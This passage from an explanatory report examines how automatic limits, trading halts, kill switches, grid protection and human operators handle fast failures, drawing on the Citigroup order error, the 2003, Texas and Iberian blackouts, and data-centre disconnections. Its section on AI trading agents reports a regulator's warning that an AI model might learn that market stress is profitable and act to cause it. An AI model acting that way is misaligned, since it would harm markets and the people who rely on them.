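| Market-wide halt at 7% or 13% | The S&P 500 falls that far below the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading stops | 15 minutes | The exchanges, on a fixed timetable |
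| Market-wide halt at 20% | The S&P 500 falls that far at any time of day | All share trading stops | The rest of the day | The exchanges, on the next trading day |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or an automatic limit | The firm or exchange cancels open orders and may block new ones | No fixed time | Whoever used the switch |

The limits replace a little of the operator's judgement, and the halts replace only the delay.

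### Limits inside the firm

Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke, requires American brokers to check orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires any broker connected to an exchange to limit its financial exposure systematically, including when customers trade through its connection. The broker's software must reject orders that would exceed a credit limit or whose price or size looks wrong. The rule's stated aim extends to "the stability of the financial system", as quoted in *Market Access* by FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body. But each broker chooses its own limits, so a firm can have every required control and still set the limits too loosely.

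The EU's version is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. It requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat before the system disables it. A repeat limit might have stopped Knight's router.

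A firm may override its own limits to send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. They can take as long as they need, because the order does no harm while it is blocked.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader had typed the value into a field meant for the number of units. The basket contained 349 shares from several European markets.

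| Step | Value still able to trade |
|---|---|
| The trader loads the basket | $444 billion |
| Blocks in the order system stop part of it, and the trader confirms the rest | $196 billion |
| The trading system blocks seven orders | $189 billion |
| More controls suspend 242 orders while the selling is under way | About $26 billion |
| The trader cancels everything that remains | None, but Citigroup has sold $1.4 billion of shares |

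Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit, soft blocks that a trader could override and hard blocks that a trader could not. The basket produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The trader overrode the other 646 together, without having to read them all.

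The trader then clicked "OK" on a second window showing the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended sale. Having a person approve the order twice delayed it and gave Citigroup someone to hold responsible, but added no useful judgement.

The hard blocks were also too loose. Citigroup allowed orders of up to $2 billion for each stock in a basket. The $444 billion basket contained 349 stocks, so the average order was about $1.3 billion and passed. In a $58 million basket of the same stocks, the average order would have been about $170,000. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which is still about 1,500 times that average. A limit on the basket's total value would have been a much better safeguard, and Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013.

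People whose job was to watch for such errors missed it too. The usual monitoring team was short of staff because of leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. Another team saw only eight of the alerts it should have seen because its software had filtered out the rest. It e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

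The Citigroup trader found the mistake after about 15 minutes. The trader had time to catch it because a program was spreading the orders over the day and had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion by then. An index of continental European shares had already fallen just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup staff had been checking newswires to find out why prices were moving. The firm lost $48 million on the trades and paid the two regulators about £62 million in fines.

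The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' pre-trade controls after this crash. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that a limit a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block, and that traders shouldn't get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order. Someone retyping a number is more likely to notice an error than someone clicking a button. The briefing, which isn't legally binding, also says that repeated soft blocks should alert monitoring staff.

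### Price bands on single shares

Once an order leaves the firm, it is subject to the exchange's own limits. American exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) after the Flash Crash to stop individual shares from trading far from their recent price. Under the rules described in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either side of that average for large companies' shares above $3, 10% for most other shares above $3, and 20% for shares between 75 cents and $3.

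If a large company's reference price is $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If sellers lower their best offer to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers accept the offer or sellers cancel it in that time, trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses on an average day. Only 11% of limit states led to a pause. The fifteen seconds of a limit state are too short for most people to diagnose a fault, so programs probably resolved many of the rest. During a five-minute pause, the trader in the earlier two-minute example could diagnose the fault, get permission and shut the program down with three minutes to spare.

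Because the reference price follows the market, the band restricts how fast a share can fall more than how far. If a price falls steadily by r per cent a minute, the five-minute average is about 2.5 minutes behind it, so

gap between price and average ≈ 2.5 · r

A share falling by 1.5% a minute trades about 3.7% below its recent average price. The exchanges update the reference price only when that average has moved by 1%, so the share can trade about 4.7% below the reference price and still be inside a 5% band. At this rate, a share whose trades were evenly spread could lose 14% in ten minutes without a pause.

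Most mini flash crashes are also far too small to reach the band, since a move of 0.8% can qualify as one. Even the 14% fall in Ambac's shares in 2009 would have stayed inside today's band, which allows such low-priced shares to move 20%, but the 26% jump in Super Micro's shares would have reached it.

The exchanges that run the LULD Plan believe it has reduced the harm from sudden price moves and mistaken trades, though they are judging their own system. On its worst day, 24 August 2015, the plan triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities after steep falls in Chinese shares. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

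Such a fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket, because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. If trading in either is paused, a firm can't complete the trade safely. Many firms held back that morning, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Some paused repeatedly because the price hit a new band soon after each reopening. The pauses weren't the only cause, since the market was already short of offers when it opened, but they obstructed the trading that would have brought prices back into line. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen.

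### Price bands at night

American exchanges plan to start trading through most of the night in December 2026, and will use wider price bands during those hours. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August, sets bands of 20% between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The bands are calculated from the day's closing price and the last trade before 7:45 p.m., and stay fixed all night. For shares worth $1 or more, the band is at least $3 each way, so a $5 share could trade between $2 and $8.

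Trading doesn't pause automatically when a price reaches the night band. The listing exchange can choose to halt the share, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band, and the share then stays halted until the night session ends. This lets the exchange use judgement, which the daytime rule doesn't allow, but it also makes the halt depend on how quickly the exchange notices a problem at night. The SEC treats the arrangement as temporary, and the exchanges will use data from the first months of night trading to propose a permanent one.

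### Halts for the whole market

Market-wide halts respond to falls in the S&P 500, not in individual shares. A 7% fall in the index halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On three of those days the index closed below the level that triggered the halt, down 7.6% on 9 March, 9.5% on 12 March and 12.0% on 16 March. On 18 March it closed down 5.2%.

The halts may still have worked. The news was bad, and a halt should give people time to take in bad news without hiding it. In 2021, a working group led by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. But the exchanges were again assessing their own rules, and nobody can tell how those days would have gone without a halt.

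The main argument against halts is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt and so trigger it. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5%, a 7% fall triggers a 15-minute halt, and an investor has to raise cash within ten minutes. A halt would make that impossible, so the investor sells now instead of waiting for a better price. If many investors do the same, the index reaches the 7% threshold sooner, or reaches it when it otherwise wouldn't have.

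In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, and again on 7 January, when it fell from 5% to 7% within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rules that evening. The limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six or seven in the United States, so anyone who wanted to sell before the market closed had good reason to hurry.

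The magnet effect is hard to measure because a market that has fallen 6% often keeps falling for other reasons. Researchers therefore test whether prices move faster as they approach a limit. A 2003 study by Cho, Russell and colleagues found that they did in Taiwan, but mainly when prices were rising towards the upper limit. A 2007 study by Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange. Reaching a limit there led to a short auction, after which trading continued, so traders had less to fear from it. The effect probably depends a great deal on how long a halt stops people trading.

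### Alerts and kill switches

If the limits fail, someone has to notice the problem and stop it. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team at the firm to monitor its trading in real time, with software that produces an alert within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must meet the same five-second deadline under the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, and must also limit how fast members can send orders.

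The EU's five-second limit applies only to detection. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", but no time limit is set for this. In the two-minute trading example, detection took 15 seconds, so meeting the EU limit would cut the total from 120 seconds to 110. Even in five seconds, Knight built up about $12.5 million of unwanted positions. At Citigroup, nobody acted on the alerts, so faster alerts would have made no difference.

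RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", meaning that a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. This information would have helped Knight's staff trace their unwanted shares. But cancelling open orders doesn't reverse completed trades or stop a faulty program from sending new orders, so Knight would also have had to disconnect the router.

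A separate part of RTS 6 requires firms to have trained staff, a policy on when to use the kill switch, and a way to shut down the program without disrupting the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year. They must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This is a modest test, since some firms faced a nearly tenfold rise in volume during the Flash Crash.

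EU exchanges have kill switches too, which they can use if a member cannot cancel its own orders. A second switch outside the firm is useful when the fault has also disabled the firm's controls.

### Delays too short for people

Some exchanges deliberately slow trading at all times. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. It receives prices from other exchanges without this delay, so it can update certain customers' orders before a faster trader takes advantage of an old price. If IEX also delayed those prices by the same amount, the faster trader's order would still arrive first.

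A frequent batch auction also makes small speed advantages matter less. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and matches them all at a single price instead of handling them one by one. If one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another, the difference matters only when news arrives so late in the interval that the faster firm makes the auction and the slower one misses it. With an interval of a tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, that happens about once in 10,000 times.

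Neither design gives a person time to act. Even pressing a button in response to a signal takes as long as about 600 of IEX's delays or two whole auctions. These designs can make markets fairer or cheaper to trade in, but they don't restore the pause that existed when a person had to carry out a step.

They could also have side effects. Johnson warned in 2017 that nobody knew how IEX's delay would affect the wider network of exchanges. His example was half a second of trading in shares of Suncor, a Canadian energy company. Three batches of late price reports each arrived a few milliseconds before the price changed abruptly. He thinks some programs treated each batch as a burst of new trading and reacted to it. These delays were accidental and this is only one example, but it shows how a delay could trigger programs together instead of restraining them.

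### A market without common halts

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many separate platforms, and nobody can halt trading on all of them. On Friday 10 October 2025, after American share trading had ended for the week, President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 10% that day, and platforms forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money.

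This selling triggered more selling. When a borrower's collateral falls too far in value, a platform's software sells the position to protect the platform. The sale lowers the price, which leaves other borrowers short of collateral. Prices also diverged between platforms. A token designed to be worth one dollar fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest platform, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere.

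Shareholders had the weekend to think, and by Sunday Trump had softened his tone. On Monday the S&P 500 rose by about 1.6%. The comparison with crypto is imperfect, because crypto traders borrow far more heavily than most shareholders, and a halt on one platform would have left the price free to fall on the others. Still, the weekend delayed trading long enough for the news to change, though nobody had designed it as a safety measure. The new night sessions will remove part of the similar delay that now exists on weekdays.

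### AI trading agents

Regulators worry that AI could make trading programs behave even more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using AI might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It added that an AI model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. The committee had not observed either of these, but the crowding model of mini flash crashes, in which many traders share a few strategies, gives some reason for concern.

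Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies the existing rules to it. Firms must be able to explain how AI affects their trading programs' decisions. They must also retest a program after any substantial change, and ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a substantial change that nobody has tested. This is a particular danger with a model that is continually retrained on new data. Trading programs are not currently on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, though the list comes up for review every year.

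ESMA also counts trading as algorithmic if software chooses the price, timing or quantity of orders, even when a trader approves each one. A firm therefore can't avoid the limits and alerts by adding human approval. Citigroup's trader, who approved $196 billion of orders, illustrates why approval alone shouldn't be enough.

Many firms will rent AI trading tools instead of building them. ESMA says a firm must be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm at any time without the supplier's consent. That works well when one firm's program goes wrong. But if dozens of firms rent the same model and switch it off within the same minute, their offers to buy disappear together, as many offers did in May 2010. RTS 6 makes each firm responsible for shutting down without disrupting the market, but a firm can test only its own shutdown.

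## Power grids: automatic protection and control-room operators

A power grid can't stop for 15 minutes and then start again, as a stock exchange can, because it stores very little electricity and supply has to match demand at every moment. When something fails, the grid has to disconnect the faulty part, or some of its customers, so that the rest keeps running.

People were never fast enough to make the quickest of these disconnections, so operators use their judgement mostly in advance, by keeping the grid in a state where the automatic equipment can protect it. They are also held accountable for that state afterwards.

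### Layers of protection

| Layer | Acts within | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays and circuit breakers | Tens of milliseconds | Disconnect a short-circuited line or machine |
| Inertia | No delay | Heavy spinning generators give up some of their energy of motion, which slows any change in frequency |
| Automatic frequency response | About a second to half a minute | Power stations and batteries change their output by themselves |
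| Automatic load shedding | A fraction of a second, once the frequency falls to a set level | Relays disconnect blocks of customers |
| Automatic generation control | Tens of seconds to minutes | A central computer adjusts power stations to bring the frequency back to normal |
| Operators | Minutes | Reroute power, start power stations, order more load shedding |

The times are typical values. Exact measurements for the top layer come from Virginia in July 2024, when one line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), reports that relays and breakers cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds. NERC writes the reliability rules for grids in the United States and Canada.

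This kind of relay protects one line or machine without regard to the rest of the grid. The next four layers protect the balance between supply and demand, which engineers can read from the frequency. Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If demand exceeds supply, all the generators slow down together and the frequency falls.

None of these layers can make up for a badly prepared grid. Suppose two lines each carry 600 megawatts (MW) into a city, and each can safely carry 1,000 MW. If one short-circuits, its relay correctly disconnects it, but the other line now has to carry 1,200 MW and starts to overheat. The mistake was letting the total rise above 1,000 MW before the fault. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line or power station. After a loss, they typically have about 30 minutes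 to prepare for the next one.

### How quickly the frequency falls

When a grid suddenly loses some of its supply, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost supply and S is the total rated power of the generators. The inertia constant H is the number of seconds for which the generators could deliver their rated power from their kinetic energy alone, so their stored energy is H · S. The 2 is there because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so slowing down by 1% releases about 2% of it.

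The table shows what happens on a 50 Hz grid that loses 10% of its supply, so that ΔP/S is 0.1.

| Inertia constant H | Initial fall in frequency | Time to fall by 1 Hz at that rate | Longest time to replace the lost supply if the fall is to stay within 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.5 Hz per second | 2 s | 4 s |
| 2 s | 1.25 Hz per second | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |

A fall of 1 Hz matters because continental Europe begins automatic load shedding at 49 Hz. The last column assumes that other power stations and batteries make up the loss at a steady pace. The frequency then falls more and more slowly until supply matches demand again. Its average rate of fall is half the initial rate, which doubles the time available.

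No control-room operator could identify the failed power station and replace its output in four seconds, let alone 1.6. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and usually add little or no inertia, so H tends to fall as they replace conventional power stations. But these electronics can respond faster than a steam turbine.

The formula gives only the initial rate, before any automatic response. It treats the grid as one machine with a single frequency, although frequency initially changes faster near the fault. It leaves out the small benefit from many motors drawing less power as they slow down. It also keeps H · S unchanged, although losing a power station removes its inertia. If the lost 10% of supply held 10% of the inertia, the first rate in the table would be 0.56 Hz per second instead of 0.5.

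### North America, August 2003

Operators had plenty of time to react on 14 August 2003, when a blackout hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

The trouble began in the Ohio control room of a utility called FirstEnergy. Its alarm software stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and the operators didn't know. Computer staff restarted the failed servers without telling the operators that the alarms were still not working. Neighbouring companies rang to ask about lines that had tripped, but the operators saw no alarms and doubted the callers.

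Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The first was carrying less than half its rated load. Each relay correctly disconnected its line, and the power moved to other lines, which began to overload. At 4:05:57 a fourth major line, from Sammis to Star, disconnected. The failures then spread across eight states and Ontario, and the cascade was essentially over by 4:13.

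The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concludes that the blackout could have been prevented. By about 3:45, when people in Ohio and at neighbouring grids began to realise how serious the situation was, the only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron. Operators had until just before 4:05:57 to do this, an hour after the first of the three lines failed and nearly two hours after the alarms failed, but nobody gave the order. 1,500 MW was about 2% of what the blackout eventually cut off.

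The Sammis–Star line had no short circuit. Its relay was of a common type that divides voltage by current. In a short circuit, the current rises sharply and the voltage drops, so the ratio becomes very small. An overloaded line on a weak grid also has a high current and a low voltage. For example, a line at 199,000 volts and 1,000 amps has a ratio of 199 ohms. If the current doubles and the voltage sags by 10%, the ratio falls to about 90 ohms. A backup relay may be set to act below 100 ohms so that it can also detect faults on lines further away. That relay would disconnect the overloaded line.

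The relay operated as engineers had set it to, and so did many others in the minutes that followed. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it from damage but shifts its power to neighbouring lines, whose relays may then disconnect them too. To address this, NERC later adopted a standard that generally requires relays to tolerate a current of 150% of the line's emergency rating, even when the voltage has dropped to 85%. One stated purpose is to avoid interfering with operators' ability to take remedial action. An overloaded line can take minutes to overheat, so operators have some time to act if the relay does not disconnect it first.

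NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also traces the causes to the decisions and failures to act of people and organisations, adding that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". The task force that investigated the blackout asked for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, which Congress made possible in 2005. It also recommended protecting operators from retaliation and lawsuits if they disconnect customers under approved guidelines. Operators who disconnect customers in time to prevent a blackout receive complaints and have no proof that one was coming, so without such protection, waiting is safer for their careers.

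### Texas, February 2021

Operators in Texas did shed load in time during the severe cold spell of February 2021, when frozen equipment and a shortage of gas shut down power stations across the state. The official inquiry is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid. FERC and NERC said in a summary that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand the Texas grid had recorded that year.

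At about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, ordered local utilities to disconnect customers to cut demand by 1,000 MW. Power stations kept failing, and at 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. If the frequency had stayed below that level for nine minutes, relays could have begun disconnecting the remaining power stations to prevent damage, which would probably have brought down the whole grid.

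ERCOT ordered further cuts, bringing the total to 10,500 MW by shortly after 2:00 a.m., and the frequency was back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, with 4 minutes and 37 seconds to spare. The last moment a person could have changed the outcome was therefore around 2:00 a.m., or in practice a few minutes earlier, because local utilities needed time to carry out each order.

The frequency fell to a low of 59.3 Hz, according to Coleman's NERC presentation *2021 Cold Weather*. The first stage of automatic load shedding in Texas begins at that frequency, so the operators' orders stopped the fall almost exactly where automatic load shedding would have started. The operators had time to act because the grid lost power stations one after another, over most of an hour. If the same capacity had failed at once, only the automatic layers could have responded.

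The load shedding that saved the grid lasted 70.5 hours and left people without heating in freezing weather. According to FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*, it was the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history, at 20,000 MW, and affected more than 4.5 million people. Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts, but many couldn't because they had to keep power on in circuits that supplied hospitals and other critical users.

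They also had to keep some customers connected so that the automatic relays could disconnect them if the frequency fell again. Manual and automatic load shedding draw on the same customers, so an operator who disconnects the wrong circuits leaves less load for the relays, which act faster, to shed. The inquiry recommended keeping the two groups of circuits as separate as possible. Some of the cuts also hit gas facilities that nobody had listed as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. The operators' choices depended on the accuracy of that list, which needed to be corrected before the winter.

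### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

A voltage failure blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission operators. Two people from unaffected countries led its panel of 49 experts.

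Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment on the grid without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. A long line that carries little power produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so the voltage rises. Generators can absorb the surplus, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

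That morning, voltages in Spain varied noticeably from 10:30. Power and voltage on the grid then oscillated in two main episodes, at 12:03 and 12:19, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Operators reduced exports to France and connected more lines in southern Spain, and the oscillations died down. But both measures reduced the power on each line, which raised the voltage.

Power Magazine reports that the operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations made the voltage dip. They now needed to reconnect them. Spanish operators switched these reactors by hand, and it takes time to decide on a switch and carry it out. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

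| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

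The whole sequence in the table took 24 seconds, and most of it happened within five. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. Small rooftop solar systems also switched off, so the homes they had been supplying began to draw from the grid. As local networks drew more from the transmission grid, flows on some lines fell further, which raised the voltage again.

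Automatic load shedding worked but couldn't stop the collapse. Its relays respond to low frequency, and the grid was short of supply by the time they acted. But disconnecting customers also takes power off the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so load shedding could not correct the high voltage that had come first. ENTSO-E recommends updating grid defence plans to deal with fast changes in voltage.

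According to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. Even the scale for classifying incidents was too slow to count this as a violation, because it requires high voltage to last more than 30 seconds.

Spain also had a narrow margin between its maximum operating voltage and the level at which generators could disconnect. Its 400-kilovolt grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators could disconnect at about 440 kilovolts (10% above nominal), which left a margin of about 5 kilovolts in Spain and 20 in Portugal. Some generators disconnected too early because many protection settings didn't match the rules or the needs of the grid. The voltage measured near Badajoz was only 435.4 kilovolts when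 the first line there tripped, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, although the panel warned that the loss of generation could already have affected that reading.

Once the generators began to disconnect, no operator could have saved the grid. The last moment depends on the remedy:

- Connecting more shunt reactors might have helped until about 12:32, but operators would have needed to start several minutes earlier.
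- Power stations that could control voltage had to start much sooner. The quickest one available needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). To help at 12:33, it needed the order by about 11:00, an hour before the first main oscillation.
- The day before, the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, could have scheduled more of these power stations as a precaution.

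The dispute over blame is mainly about that last decision. According to The Star's *Miscalculation by Spanish power grid operator REE led to massive blackout* (2025), Spain's energy minister said that the grid lacked voltage control and that Red Eléctrica had calculated it didn't need more such power stations at midday. Red Eléctrica (2026) replies that the European report found no breach on its part, and blames oscillations, improper disconnections and generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required.

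The engineering findings give some support to both. ENTSO-E found that some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than they should have. But pv magazine notes that operators also had no real-time view of the gap between what the grid needed and what generators supplied. ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to assign liability and left that to national authorities.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), says that a lack of inertia did not cause the collapse, although some commentators blamed it. The frequency formula above therefore doesn't explain this blackout. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency, but the rising voltage would still have disconnected the generators.

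| Event | Warning before the critical point | Last moment for a person to change the outcome | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | An hour from the first major line failure | Just before 4:05:57 p.m., by shedding at least 1,500 MW | Didn't realise the danger until late, and shed no load |
| Texas, 2021 | Days of forecasts, then about half an hour of falling supply | About 2:00 a.m., by shedding load | Shed 10,500 MW and prevented a collapse |
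| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Half an hour of oscillations | About 11:00 a.m. for another power station, and a few minutes before 12:32 for reactors | Stopped the oscillations, but had too little time to control the voltage |

Faster operators wouldn't have helped much in any of these cases. FirstEnergy's operators needed working alarms, and Spain's needed equipment that controlled voltage automatically. ENTSO-E says this technology already exists.

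### Data centres that disconnect together

The generators in Spain disconnected to protect themselves, and large customers can do the same. The short circuits in Virginia in July 2024 caused data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to leave the grid at once. Their own equipment, not a utility, switched them to batteries and backup generators.

The line failed because a lightning arrester broke, and automatic equipment then tried to reconnect the line. This is normally sensible, since most faults on overhead lines are brief. The equipment at each end of the line tried three times, and the first attempts at the two ends coincided, so the original fault and the reconnection attempts produced six short voltage dips.

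Many data centres count such dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation, calls this rule "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

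Both pieces of automation and the relays worked as designed, but the combination caused the problem. The dips came in three pairs. If the pairs had been more than a minute apart, there would never have been three dips in one minute, and the counting rule wouldn't have applied. However, a gap that long would also have delayed restoring the line after an ordinary lightning strike. NERC recommends that utilities consider this kind of load loss when they set up automatic reconnection.

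Losing customers raises a grid's frequency and voltage, the opposite of losing a power station. In this event the frequency reached only 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Operators brought the voltage back down by disconnecting some capacitors, which raise voltage. They had time because the grid was large and the event was comparatively small.

A much larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, a 230-kilovolt line failed at 7:56 a.m. and its protection correctly disconnected it. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which pushed up the voltage and led another 1,099 MW of load to leave the grid. In all, PJM's load fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%, its largest event of this kind.

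The second wave resembles the Spanish cascade, except that customers disconnected instead of generators. In both cases, each disconnection raised the voltage, and the higher voltage caused more disconnections. In Virginia, this stopped after two waves. Operators then reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, inside the 30 minutes that NERC allows, but the disconnections had ended before operators could have prevented any of them.

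NERC (2026) has found many such losses since 2022, in Texas as well as the eastern grid, and says planning studies had not predicted them. It issued recommendations to utilities in September 2025 and found from the replies that they generally lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". Among other things, utilities should:

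- collect data centres' protection settings and model what they will do in a fault
- test new sites, where possible, with the voltage 10% too high and 10% too low
- make sure that an ordinary, correctly cleared fault doesn't cause data centres to disconnect
- set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres

Only the last of these actions involves operators while the grid is running. A phone call is too slow to help during a disconnection that takes seconds, but it can help beforehand, if an operator asks a data centre to use less power, and afterwards, if thousands of megawatts of demand are about to reconnect all at once. The other actions all move the decision to the planning stage.

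Utilities had to report to NERC by 3 August on what they had done, but they face no penalty for doing nothing. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for these customers by the end of the year. The first phase won't require data centres to stay connected through a brief disturbance, but NERC expects to add that in 2027. PJM (2026) proposed its own requirement in September, covering both existing and new sites.

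Grid operators have dealt with this problem before with wind and solar farms, many of which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their electronics were set. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. A data centre's owner has good reason to disconnect early and run on generators, since the computers are worth more than a few hours of fuel. Each of these settings is reasonable for one site but dangerous when hundreds of sites share it. The trading firms that all paused at 2:45 on the afternoon of the Flash Crash created a similar danger.

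### AI in the control room

Most of the AI in grid control rooms in 2025 and 2026 forecasts or advises. Britain's system operator uses machine learning to predict solar output over the next few hours from satellite images. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of a generative AI program that reads reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been searching by hand. The Dutch operator TenneT has a tool that suggests ways to switch lines to relieve the next day's congestion, and planners choose among them.

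These uses leave a person minutes or hours to catch a mistake. They may still miss it, because people who rely on an automated aid overlook many of the problems it fails to detect. A forecasting error can matter as much as a switching error, because operators use forecasts to decide how many power stations to have ready. In Spain, operators made that decision a day before the blackout.

Some switching is already automatic, but it generally relies on conventional programs. Many local networks have software that locates a damaged section and reroutes power around it, often within a minute or so. The French operator RTE has installed controllers that can switch equipment and limit wind farm output in a small area without an operator's approval, though engineers decide beforehand which actions are allowed. Qualified operators still authorise the major decisions on the transmission grid, including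 orders to shed load. EU law classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk.

Since 2019 RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs try to keep a simulated grid working as demand changes and lines fail. The programs can reconnect lines, change how lines connect at a substation, and adjust power stations. Changing the connections costs little, but a large grid has far too many combinations for an operator to try them all. The best programs kept the grid running in many situations where doing nothing led to a blackout, and some found switching sequences that a person would probably not have tried.

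Successful entries usually combined learning with other methods. Many left the grid alone until a line came close to its limit, then used a learned model to pick a few promising actions and simulated each one before choosing. This check works only if the simulator is accurate. In 2021 the organisers also asked for programs to warn an operator when they predicted they would fail, and limited the number of warnings. A program could therefore lose marks for warning too late or not at all, and for warning unnecessarily.

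These programs usually act once every five simulated minutes, so they do the operator's job rather than the relay's. The simulator calculates a steady flow of power at each step and leaves out the fast changes in voltage and frequency between steps. The Spanish grid collapsed in 24 seconds, less than a tenth of the time between steps, so training in this simulator would not have included anything like it.

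## Cyber defence: the speed of attacks and automatic containment

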